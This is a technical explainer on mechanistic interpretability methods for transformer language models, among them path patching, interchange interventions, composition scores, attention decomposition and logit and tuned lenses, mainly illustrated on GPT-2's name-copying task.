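Researchers still test methods on this small model and task, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because the right answer is a single token and the sentences are easy to vary. They now use path patching on larger models too. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a modified version to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The sender was the attention output of several neighbouring layers at the last position, and the receiver was the model's final output. They replaced the sender's message with the one from the same prompt without "not", and counted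 how often the model switched to the wrong answer. Attention in the middle layers had the largest effect.

Zhou and colleagues point out that such a switch could push the model towards the wrong answer either by removing the message about "not an amphibian" or by inserting the one about "an amphibian". They therefore also ran a test that only removes information, in which the last position could attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt. In Llama, this restriction lowered accuracy on negated prompts when applied around layer 14 and raised it around layer 17. Some of the later heads evidently supply a misleading association. Cutting off all attention from the best layer onwards raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%.

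Their version of path patching also held the attention weights in all other layers fixed, so it would miss a message that works by changing where a later head attends. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 send this kind of message to the name mover heads, and most of their effect on those heads would disappear if the attention weights were fixed.

### Swapping a variable

Patching shows that a message affects the output, but a theory of what the message means should also predict how the output will change. An interchange intervention tests such a prediction. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task, called a high-level causal model, and proposes that part of an activation holds one of the algorithm's variables. They then copy that part from a source run into a base run, and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give for the base input with that variable set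 to its value from the source run.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task. The algorithm determines whether the repeated name is the first or second one mentioned, then returns the other name. The base is the usual sentence, where the repeated name, "John", comes second. The source is "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the repeated name comes first. If we copy only the repeated name's position from the source into the base, the algorithm excludes the first name, "Mary", and returns "John". A network that uses position should do the same. If the copied part instead held an instruction to avoid "Tom", the answer should stay "Mary", because "Tom" doesn't appear in the base sentence.

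The share of swaps where network and algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. The variable may lie along a direction that isn't any single neuron, so researchers often use distributed alignment search, which learns the direction. For a direction *v* of length one, the swap is

$$m' = m_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot m_{\text{source}} - v \cdot m_{\text{base}}\big)\, v .$$

The method adjusts *v* until the swaps produce the predicted answers, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

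Wu and colleagues reached an accuracy of about 70% using one direction in the residual stream after layer 8. The stream entering that layer gave about 11% and the layer's attention output about 48%, so much of the usable position information arrives through attention in this layer. Leaving out heads 6 and 10, the two inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had found there, lowered accuracy the most. Each head alone scored 0%. A single head could still contribute, because the measure counts only swaps that change the model's answer, and moving the logit difference halfway to zero doesn't change it.

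### Later parts that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying, an effect called self-repair. They identified eight of these backup heads. Four already behaved much like name movers, while others behaved quite differently. The two heads that normally reduce the logit difference also changed, and one began to increase it. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes self-repair, but they did not test this.

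Removing only the name movers would have suggested that the model barely uses them. One possible remedy is to hold later heads at their original outputs so that they can't react, as path patching does. This is how the name movers were first identified. Another is to remove the suspected backups along with the main heads. Holding later heads fixed shows how much the message contributed in the ordinary run, while leaving them free shows what the model would do without it. The name movers normally produce the answer, even though the model could produce it without them.

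### Messages the receiver never meets

An intervention can also create an activation that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates between natural activations will eventually do this unless the set of natural activations is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. Suppose the natural activations instead fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, and found that the altered activations differed from natural ones in all three.

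They argue that making an activation unnatural is harmless if the unnatural part does not affect the receiver, as when the receiver multiplies the activation by a matrix *W* and the added vector *e* satisfies *We* = 0. It is harmful if the unnatural part triggers a pathway that is inactive in normal use. The output may then change as the hypothesis predicts, but through a mechanism the model does not normally use. As a partial remedy, they add a term to the alignment's training loss that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. In a model with seven billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy.

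*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, automates a check. It records the mean μ and covariance Σ of a component's normal activations, and measures how far a patched activation *a* lies from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)} .$$

By default, it flags any activation with *D* above 2, and classifies that activation as pernicious if the patch changed the output by at least a tenth of the original difference. A threshold of 2 is much too low for long vectors. The typical distance of a normally distributed vector from its mean is about the square root of its number of entries, or 28 for the 768 entries of GPT-2 small's stream, so the default would flag nearly every natural activation. The classification is also rough, because a successful patch should have a large effect, and an unnatural activation with little effect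 on one output may still affect another.

### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a case where the problem is especially hard to notice. Suppose a message is (1, 0) when the repeated name comes first and (−1, 0) when it comes second. The receiver reads only the second coordinate, which is always 0, so it gets no information about the names. Replacing the whole message (−1, 0) with (1, 0) leaves the receiver's input at 0.

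Now we patch only along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source message extends $1/\sqrt{2}$ along it and the base message $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the result is

$$m' = (-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0, 1).$$

The receiver's input is now 1, and its behaviour may change just as if it had received the position of the name. The diagonal combines a direction that carries the information but does not affect the receiver with one that could affect the receiver but never varies. A method that searches for directions with the desired effect can easily find such a combination.

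Makelov and colleagues found one in GPT-2 small. The feed-forward layer in layer 8 lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers, and earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activation have no effect on anything later. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for name position in this activation and another in the residual stream. They then split each direction into a part that can affect the receiver and a part that can't. For the residual stream direction, they treated the name movers as the receiver. A decrease of more than 100% means that the patch made the model prefer the wrong name on average, as intended.

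| What they replaced | Decrease in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part with an effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part with an effect | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feed-forward layer, replacing the activation along one direction had a far larger effect than replacing the whole activation, and most of that effect depended on a component that can't influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no earlier part of the network can bypass the intervention.

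Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They consider a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, which stores its input *x* as (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so it returns *x*. Makelov and colleagues treat the direction of the third coordinate as the true route. Wu and colleagues remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the full effect. By the test that Makelov and colleagues proposed, even the direction they treat as the true route would be an illusion.

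This figure depends on keeping the shortened vector at its reduced length, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length one. After rescaling, the patch gives 5, the full effect, which weakens Wu and colleagues' case, although they write that rescaling would strengthen it. The supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because the toy output depends on only one direction and whatever remains of the vector must point along it. So the toy network can't settle the dispute. The test can distinguish candidates in GPT-2, where the stream receives 768 dimensions from the feed-forward layer.

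Their deeper objection is that natural activations will nearly always vary in directions a receiver ignores, simply because representations are distributed. The two-coordinate example can indeed be described differently. If we take the two diagonals as the basic directions, both carry the position, and the receiver subtracts one from the other, so their effects cancel. On this description, patching one diagonal interrupts a real cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the algebra allows this, but find it implausible that such exact cancellation occurs in layer after layer. They also found directions where patching worked after they replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones, so a successful patch there is not evidence that the network learned to use the information.

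Wu and colleagues note that the feed-forward direction changed only 4% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued earlier that a single component which consistently removes half of the logit difference is significant, because three like it would change the answer. Both points are fair, but the result for the whole activation settles whether the receiver uses the message. Replacing the feed-forward layer's whole activation with the one from a sentence with the opposite name order doesn't move the model towards the wrong answer. The diagonal direction shows how one could control the model, but very little about what the model does by itself.

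The same gap appears with facts. In a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the stated location of a landmark, although replacing the whole feed-forward activation had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it could succeed by returning the source's answer. This objection is a good reason to test directions on new examples, as Makelov and colleagues did for the names. It also supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that successfully editing a fact at some layer doesn't show that the model stores it there.

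### How much a matching algorithm proves

Even perfect interchange accuracy proves little if the researcher may describe the activation in any way they like. The receiver described earlier gets two bits, A and B, and outputs A. The network just copies A, but someone might wrongly propose that it first computes *Z*, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they agree, and then recovers A by comparing *Z* with B.

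We can nevertheless translate every message (A, B) into the pair (*Z*, B) and back without losing information. Suppose the base is (1, 0), so *Z* = 1, and the source is (1, 1), so *Z* = 0. Putting the source's *Z* into the base gives *Z* = 0 and B = 0, which translates back to the message (0, 0). The receiver outputs 0, as the false algorithm predicts. The same holds for every other pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100% even though the translation, not the network, computed *Z*.

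*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves a general version of this result. If the map between activations and variables may be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, which rules out the translation above because no linear map can compute *Z* from A and B. But that restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which isn't true of every concept. The paper concludes that without this assumption, there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow for the sake of a better match.

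Evidence about the sender and the receiver can narrow the choice. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream, then separately calculated the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions typically give about 0.03. They also confirmed that the inhibition heads write along the direction they had found. The search had used only the model's final answers, so it did not force the direction to match what these heads write and read.

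## Which parts of a transformer can signal to which?

Path patching tests one route at a time and needs sentences designed for a particular task. Researchers can look for channels before choosing a task by using the weights to calculate the overlap between the directions an earlier part writes to and the directions a later part reads from.

### The composition score

A head's four matrices combine into two, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. The dot product of the query $W_Q x_i$ and the key $W_K x_j$ equals $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. The head copies $W_{OV}\, x_j$ from position *j*, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. In GPT-2 small, each of these two matrices responds to at most 64 independent directions of the 768-dimensional stream.

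Each of the three ways for a later head to read an earlier head's output has its own name and reading matrix:

| Type | What the earlier head's output changes | Reading matrix *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Key composition | How well a position matches the later head's query | $W_{QK}$ |
| Query composition | Which keys the later head's query matches | $W_{QK}^\top$ |
| Value composition | What the later head copies | $W_{OV}$ |

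The writing matrix *W* is the earlier head's $W_{OV}$ in every case. Elhage and colleagues defined the composition score of the pair as

$$C = \frac{\lVert R W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer can produce, and it can't exceed 1.

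The simplest case has a writer with one output direction and a reader with one input direction. Let $W = w\,b^\top$ and $R = a\,r^\top$, where *w* and *r* have length one. Then $RW = a\,(r \cdot w)\,b^\top$, which has norm $|r \cdot w|\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert$. The lengths of *a* and *b* cancel, leaving

$$C = |r \cdot w| = |\cos\theta| ,$$

where θ is the angle between the direction the sender writes to and the direction the receiver reads from. If *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *r* is (1, 0), the score is 0.6. This case applies directly to neurons.

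For larger matrices, Wang proves that the squared score is a weighted average of such cosines:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl} .$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared strength that belongs to its *k*-th input direction, and $q_l$ is the same for the writer's *l*-th output direction. The average can be low even when a narrow channel exists. Suppose a head writes equally strongly along 64 perpendicular directions and a later head reads equally strongly along 64. They share one direction, and all the others are perpendicular. The shared direction is a perfect channel, but it is only one of 64 × 64 pairs in the average, so the score is 1/64, or about 0.016. Two such heads with randomly oriented directions would typically score 0.036.

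### Channels of one or two dimensions

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tried to use the score to find connections that path patching had already established in GPT-2 small, such as those from the inhibition heads to the name movers in the Mary-and-John task. But pairs of heads that interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

They then split each head's matrix by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum

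$$W = \sum_k s_k\, a_k b_k^\top .$$

The input directions $b_k$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions $a_k$, and $s_k$ is the strength of term $k$. Each term reads one direction and writes one direction, so it can be scored separately. In the example above, a term that writes along the common direction scores 1/8 against the whole reading matrix, while terms that write along the other directions score 0.

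With this change, individual terms stood out. In head 6 of layer 8, an inhibition head, one of the 64 terms had a composition score with a name mover that was five standard deviations above the average term's. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant term each, and a duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two terms. In a second model, Pythia-160m, an inhibition head also used mainly one term.

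These were not simply the directions the heads write to most strongly. Merullo and colleagues measured inhibition as the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", which was about 0.7 in the normal model. About 0.3 remained when they kept only the term with the highest composition score in each inhibition head, compared with 0.04 when they kept only each head's strongest term. Deleting the highest-scoring term from one inhibition head usually reduced inhibition by 7–14%, but had little effect in one of the four heads.

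Changing the activations had a stronger effect than deleting terms from the weights. The researchers replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a point on the line that its dominant term writes to. Moving the point one way along the line made the name mover avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the name mover avoid the second. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained nothing from the sentence, so the channel must carry a position, which agrees with the patching results. When the researchers instead patched these channels between pairs of nearly identical sentences, the logit difference fell by 97.5% and the model switched its answer in 35% of cases. A direction trained to switch the answer achieved 111.5% and 45.1%. The channel directions come close without such training, so they are less suspect than directions selected for their effect on the output.

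The method failed on key composition, the route by which previous-token heads mark each position's preceding token for induction heads. No single term stood out for head 11 in layer 4 and head 5 in layer 5, a known pair of this kind, probably because an induction head has to recognise any of thousands of tokens, which takes many directions. One dimension is enough for an inhibition head, which only has to distinguish a first name from a second.

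### Too many items for three dimensions

A narrow channel should also limit what the model can do. Merullo and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-2 small shopping lists of 3 to 20 objects. Each prompt then repeated all but one of the objects in a different order, and the model had to supply the missing one. Its accuracy fell as the lists got longer, and it tended to answer with the last item whether or not that was right.

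With more than two objects, varying one inhibition channel could direct the name mover only to the first or last object. The researchers therefore varied three channels together, each from −100 to 100 in steps of 10. In this three-dimensional space, each position in the list had its own region, where the name mover attended mostly to the object at that position. Each additional object added a wedge-shaped region between those of the first and last objects. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up.

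Setting the three channels to a point in the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the region, so the model could not do this by itself. Still, the gain shows that the earlier heads fail to put the pointer in the best available place, even when there is room for it. Crowding is a further problem for longer lists, where the intervention helped less. It is less clear how much of the ordinary error rate comes from crowding, because the evidence for it is the shape of the regions, and no experiment gave the model a wider channel. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse as lists grew, though more slowly, and nobody has shown that they use the same mechanism.

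### A map of every connection

Wang returned to the undivided score and calculated it for every pair of parts that could be connected, including heads, neurons, embeddings and the unembedding. The calculations cover seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. GPT-2 small has 633 million candidate connections and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion, nearly all of them between neurons.

To judge a score, one needs to know what it would be by chance. Suppose we rotate the writer's directions at random and leave everything else alone. A random direction's squared cosines with the *d* perpendicular axes of the stream add up to one, and no axis is special, so each averages 1/*d*. The squared composition score is a weighted average of squared cosines, and therefore

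$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d} .$$

For GPT-2 small this is 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036. The average is the same for every pair, but the spread around it depends on how each matrix distributes its strength. Wang derives the spread exactly and counts how many pairs lie at least two standard deviations from chance. In GPT-2 small, most pairs of heads do:

| Type | Above chance | Below chance |
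|---|---|---|
| Key composition | 55% | 34% |
| Query composition | 61% | 27% |
| Value composition | 25% | 65% |

Averaged over the three types, between 70% and 89% of head pairs in each of the seven models were this far from chance. In untrained models, only 2–3% were this far from chance in either direction, so training must produce the pattern. After 1,000 training steps in Pythia-160m, 61% of pairs were above chance for key composition and none were below. Pairs below chance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and their share kept growing.

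Wang calls the pairs below chance avoidant and describes active suppression in value composition, but leaves open why it is so common there. Avoidance would make sense if heads had to avoid interfering with each other in a crowded stream. But two heads can still communicate when their score is below chance. The two heads that share one perfect channel would score about 40 standard deviations below chance by Wang's formula, because their other directions are all perpendicular.

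Pairs of neurons don't have this ambiguity, because each pair has only one cosine. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 pairs have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value, whereas chance would produce essentially none. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is some evidence that the model uses these connections, although two neurons can also be correlated because they respond to the same input.

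### Why the noisy score works here

The same score can be noise in one study and useful in another because it is a weighted average. Merullo and colleagues wanted to identify particular narrow channels from raw scores, but one good direction barely affects an average over thousands of pairs. Raw scores also vary for reasons unrelated to communication. Heads that concentrate their strength in a few directions have more variable scores, and heads in nearby layers share more structure than heads in distant layers.

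Wang accounts for these differences. The census compares each pair with random rotations of the same pair. To find individual connections that are exceptional even among trained pairs, Wang compares each score with the median for the same type of composition and the same distance in layers. This selects 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections between heads in GPT-2 small, of which at most 5% are expected to be false discoveries. The study then looks for patterns in the whole network of connections, which can persist even if some connections are missing. These steps do not recover a narrow channel that the average has hidden.

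The two approaches complement each other. By the undivided score, head 11 in layer 4 is the strongest key-composition writer into each of GPT-2 small's five main induction heads. These include head 5 in layer 5, so the score finds the connection that splitting the matrices missed. We would expect this if the message is spread over many directions, none of which stands out alone.

### The community that copies

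A standard algorithm for dividing networks into densely connected groups split GPT-2 small's heads into five groups, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, which Wang had identified separately by running the model on repeated random text and measuring where heads attend.

To test the community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The first block is unpredictable, while the second is easy for a model that can copy from context, so the difference in average loss between the blocks measures copying. Wang then fixed the output of selected heads at their averages:

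| Heads fixed at their averages | Copying destroyed |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The other 25 heads in the community | 72.9% |
| The whole community | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers (median) | 1.9% |

The other 25 heads include the previous-token head. Removing that head alone destroyed only 1.9% of copying, and removing the remaining 24 destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed much more than the sum of these figures, so some of the heads evidently back each other up, as in the Mary-and-John circuit. The effect is larger still in GPT-2 medium, where removing the five main induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of copying and removing the community destroyed 93.4%.

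The weights therefore contain real information about which heads work together, but they mark the boundaries of a community only loosely. Removing the 30 heads also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.7. The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the community but weren't matched for connectedness, so part of the difference could arise because well-connected heads matter more in general. In Pythia-2.8B, the community had 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which narrows the search very little. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets from the same layers destroyed 97.1% of copying, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence. Copying is also the only ability anyone has used to test the map's communities.

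### Two directions that many heads use

Wang also looked for directions in the stream that many heads use. The method adds up how strongly every head's matrices, together with the embeddings and the unembedding, align with each direction, and keeps the top ten. It then selects the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information. Wang removed both from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

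This destroyed 82–96% of copying in six models, while removing two random directions destroyed at most 3%. But it also damaged the prediction of ordinary text:

| Model | Copying destroyed | Increase in text loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

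An increase of 1.3 nats multiplies perplexity by nearly 4, and an increase of 8.6 multiplies it by more than 5,000. The Pythia models could hardly predict text after the deletion, so their failure to copy is weak evidence that it affected copying in particular. The GPT-2 results are more informative. In GPT-2 small, removing the two directions along which activations vary most destroyed 87.4% of copying, slightly less than removing Wang's directions did, but raised the text loss by 7.0 nats. Wang's directions are therefore more specific to copying, although removing them still harms much besides copying.

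Wang describes the method as using the weights alone. This is true for GPT-2, which has a matrix of position embeddings. For the Pythia models, it is true of the ten candidates but not of the final choice. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so Wang had to estimate the position information from activations.

### Which signals a prompt uses

A channel in the weights affects an attention score only if the activations at both positions have components in the relevant directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into small parts, one of which responds to forms of "to be" and contributes to a head's queries. This part is strongly active on many such words where it has no causal importance, because it affects attention only if a matching part of the key matrix is active at an earlier position. The study therefore distinguishes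 a static interaction strength, which comes from the weights, from one that depends on the data.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to find the directions in use on a particular prompt. They apply singular value decomposition to a head's $W_{QK}$, with left directions $u_k$, right directions $v_k$ and strengths $\sigma_k$. The attention score from position *i* to position *j* then splits, before scaling, into

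$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j) .$$

A term is large only if the vector at the query position has a large component along $u_k$ and the vector at the key position has a large component along $v_k$. To separate signal from noise, the method discards the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. Suppose the terms are 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2. The last four add up to −1, and including the 3 would make the sum positive, so the method discards those four and keeps the 5 and the 3 as the signal. In GPT-2 small, typically 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three.

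The number of terms used varied by head. The previous-token head, head 11 in layer 4, mostly used one term to determine where to attend. A duplicate-token head used many, as expected, since it has to detect whether two tokens are the same. When a head wasn't attending strongly to any one token, it used an entirely different set of terms. A single composition score for each pair of heads can't capture this change, because the score is the same for every prompt.

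To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella measure how much each earlier head wrote along the signal directions at the two positions. They keep the smallest group of heads that supplies at least 70% of the total, then repeat the analysis for every head in the group that places more than half its attention on one token. They started from three name movers and ran 256 Mary-and-John prompts. Many earlier heads seemed to contribute to the name movers when they used all 64 terms, but head 6 in layer 8, an inhibition head that path patching had also identified, stood out when they used only the signal terms.

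The trace overlapped moderately with the earlier circuit. When limited to the most frequent connections, it included 69% of the heads in the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found by path patching, and 52% of the trace's heads belonged to that circuit. Some of the additional heads could be part of the mechanism, since the trace also covers how the correct name gets marked early in the model, which the earlier study did not examine.

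Franco and Crovella tested connections by subtracting a signal from the stream or adding a second copy of it. Subtracting lowered the logit difference for almost all the connections they tested, and adding a copy raised it. As a control, they made the same changes along unused directions of the same head. Changing the signal only at the receiver's input barely altered the stream vector. The cosine similarity between the vectors before and after was generally above 0.999, which makes it less likely that the effects came from pushing the model into an unnatural state.

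The method assumes that singular directions correspond to things the model represents. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this. The researchers trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, with a head that should attend when one particular feature was present at the query position and another at the key position. After training, the head's leading singular directions matched those two features. They also proved that the match is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when the features overlap only a little. Nobody can observe the features directly in real models, so the evidence there is indirect. Attention scores split into a few large terms, as we would expect if singular directions aligned with features.

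### ACC++

A newer method, ACC++, makes the analysis more precise. The letters stand for attention-causal communication, the problem of finding what an earlier part must write for a head to attend where it does. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. Choose a head and two positions such that the head attends strongly from one to the other.
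2. Split the stream vector at one of these positions into the outputs of the embedding, the earlier heads and the earlier feed-forward layers.
3. Project every output onto every singular direction of the head's $W_{QK}$. Each combination of one earlier part and one direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate increases the attention weight, then remove candidates in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The candidates removed are the signals.

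The threshold is a small multiple of the weight each position would have if attention were spread evenly. For the Mary-and-John prompts, the multiple was 2.5.

The estimate in step 4 takes account of competition between positions. Let $c_{ij}$ be what candidate *i* adds to the score of position *j*, and let *s* be the position the head attends to. The method multiplies all the scores by a number *t*, which it raises gradually from 0 to 1, and recalculates the attention weights $p_j(t)$ along the way. The candidate's credit is

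$$\int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{is} - \sum_j c_{ij}\, p_j(t)\Big)\,dt .$$

A candidate that adds the same amount to every position's score gets no credit, because the weights add up to one and the two terms in the brackets cancel. This is correct, since adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. For the same reason, when the method searches for signals at the attended position, it removes each candidate from all the competing positions as well.

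ACC++ starts from the parts that directly affect the score of the answer and repeats the four steps for each head it finds. This produces a graph for a single prompt from one ordinary run of the model, without a contrasting sentence. For the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2 2B, the graphs had 87 nodes and 215 connections on average, compared with 688 and 7,086 for the original ACC method. Most signals used a single direction. The method also works for models that rotate queries and keys by position. It moves the rotation into the token vectors, so one decomposition per head is enough for all distances.

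Removing the selected signals reduces the head's attention below the threshold, but the method selects them by that test. This doesn't establish that the signals affect the model's answer. Franco and colleagues removed and boosted sets of signals in three models, and found much larger effects on the Mary-and-John task than with random signals. They describe these effects as frequent but not universal. Many signals may therefore control where a head attends without affecting the answer, perhaps because other heads supply the same information.

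The graphs are also incomplete. ACC++ can find that a feed-forward layer wrote a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the layer to write it. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and lowering it produces larger graphs.

### Descriptions of the signals

Franco and colleagues also try to describe the signals in words. A signal at one position affects attention only through what it matches at the other, so they first calculate the direction that matches it best. They then search a collection of ordinary text for pairs of tokens that strongly activate the signal and its matching direction, and a language model writes a short description of what the pairs have in common. A language model then judges whether the description fits these pairs and whether it fits random ones. They call a signal interpretable if the judge accepts the description significantly more often for the strongly activating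 pairs than for the random pairs.

By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The standard is low, because even a vague description can pass if it helps the judge do better than chance. The judge's median accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.70. The descriptions also summarise where a direction is active in general text, which may differ from its role in the prompt being studied.

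Still, they can be useful for choosing what to test. In GPT-2 small, the graphs for Mary-and-John prompts fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second. When it came second, four heads marked it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and an inhibition head wrote a matching signal at the last position. When it came first, the descriptions were vaguer, such as tokens that complete a sequence. The signals reaching one name mover at the last position in one group had a negative cosine similarity with those in the other.

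Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for the two word orders. In *Talking Heads*, however, the two positions lie on opposite sides of zero along a single inhibition channel. The negative similarity could therefore mean that the name mover receives two values of the same message, which would explain at least part of the difference more simply. To decide between these explanations, one could move the signal along that channel in both kinds of prompt and check whether the other differences in the graphs still matter.

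### What the weights leave open

The weights don't contain the activations, so they can't show how strongly a sender writes on a given text, whether another part cancels the message before it arrives, or whether the receiver's response affects the answer. They also don't show what a message is about. Merullo and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched for unknown connections to a name mover in GPT-2 small. The strongest connection came from head 3 in layer 8, which no earlier study had linked to copying.

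Finding out what this head does required running the model. The test sentences mentioned a noun and later a verb, such as "pork" followed by "eating" or "drinking". The head gave about 35% of its attention to nouns that suited the verb and about 5% to nouns that didn't, which suggested that it signals to the name mover which earlier words would make a sensible continuation. If so, adding its signal to the stream should have drawn the name mover's attention to the same words, but that attention rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and in some texts it didn't rise at all.

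## Can a message between layers be put into words?

A lens takes an activation from the middle of a computation and passes it to a decoder that turns it into words. This can suggest what a message is about more quickly than writing test sentences for a single head. But the decoder replaces the rest of the model, which would normally receive the activation and might use it in many ways before producing any text. The words therefore depend on the decoder as well as on the message.

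### The unembedding as a reader

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the stream vector $h_\ell$ after an intermediate layer ℓ and applies the model's own last steps to it, normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The final stream vector is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, so the lens in effect sets those additions to zero. It needs no training. In GPT-2, its predictions move fairly steadily towards the model's final answer layer by layer.

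The logit lens assumes that early and late layers use the same directions for the same things, and it can decode a message wrongly when they don't. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two words. The unembedding takes the score of "cat" from the first coordinate and the score of "dog" from the second. An earlier layer stores "cat" along (0, 1) and "dog" along (−1, 0), and the later layers rotate every vector clockwise by a quarter turn. If $h_\ell$ is (0, 2), the later layers add (2, −2), which gives (2, 0). Leaving out normalisation, the model predicts "cat" with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to (0, 2) and gives "dog" a probability of 0.88.

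Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a trained correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

In the example, training would find the rotation that the later layers perform:

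$$A_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_\ell \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The tuned lens therefore gives "cat" 0.88, as the model does. The constant $b_\ell$ makes up for whatever the later layers add on average.

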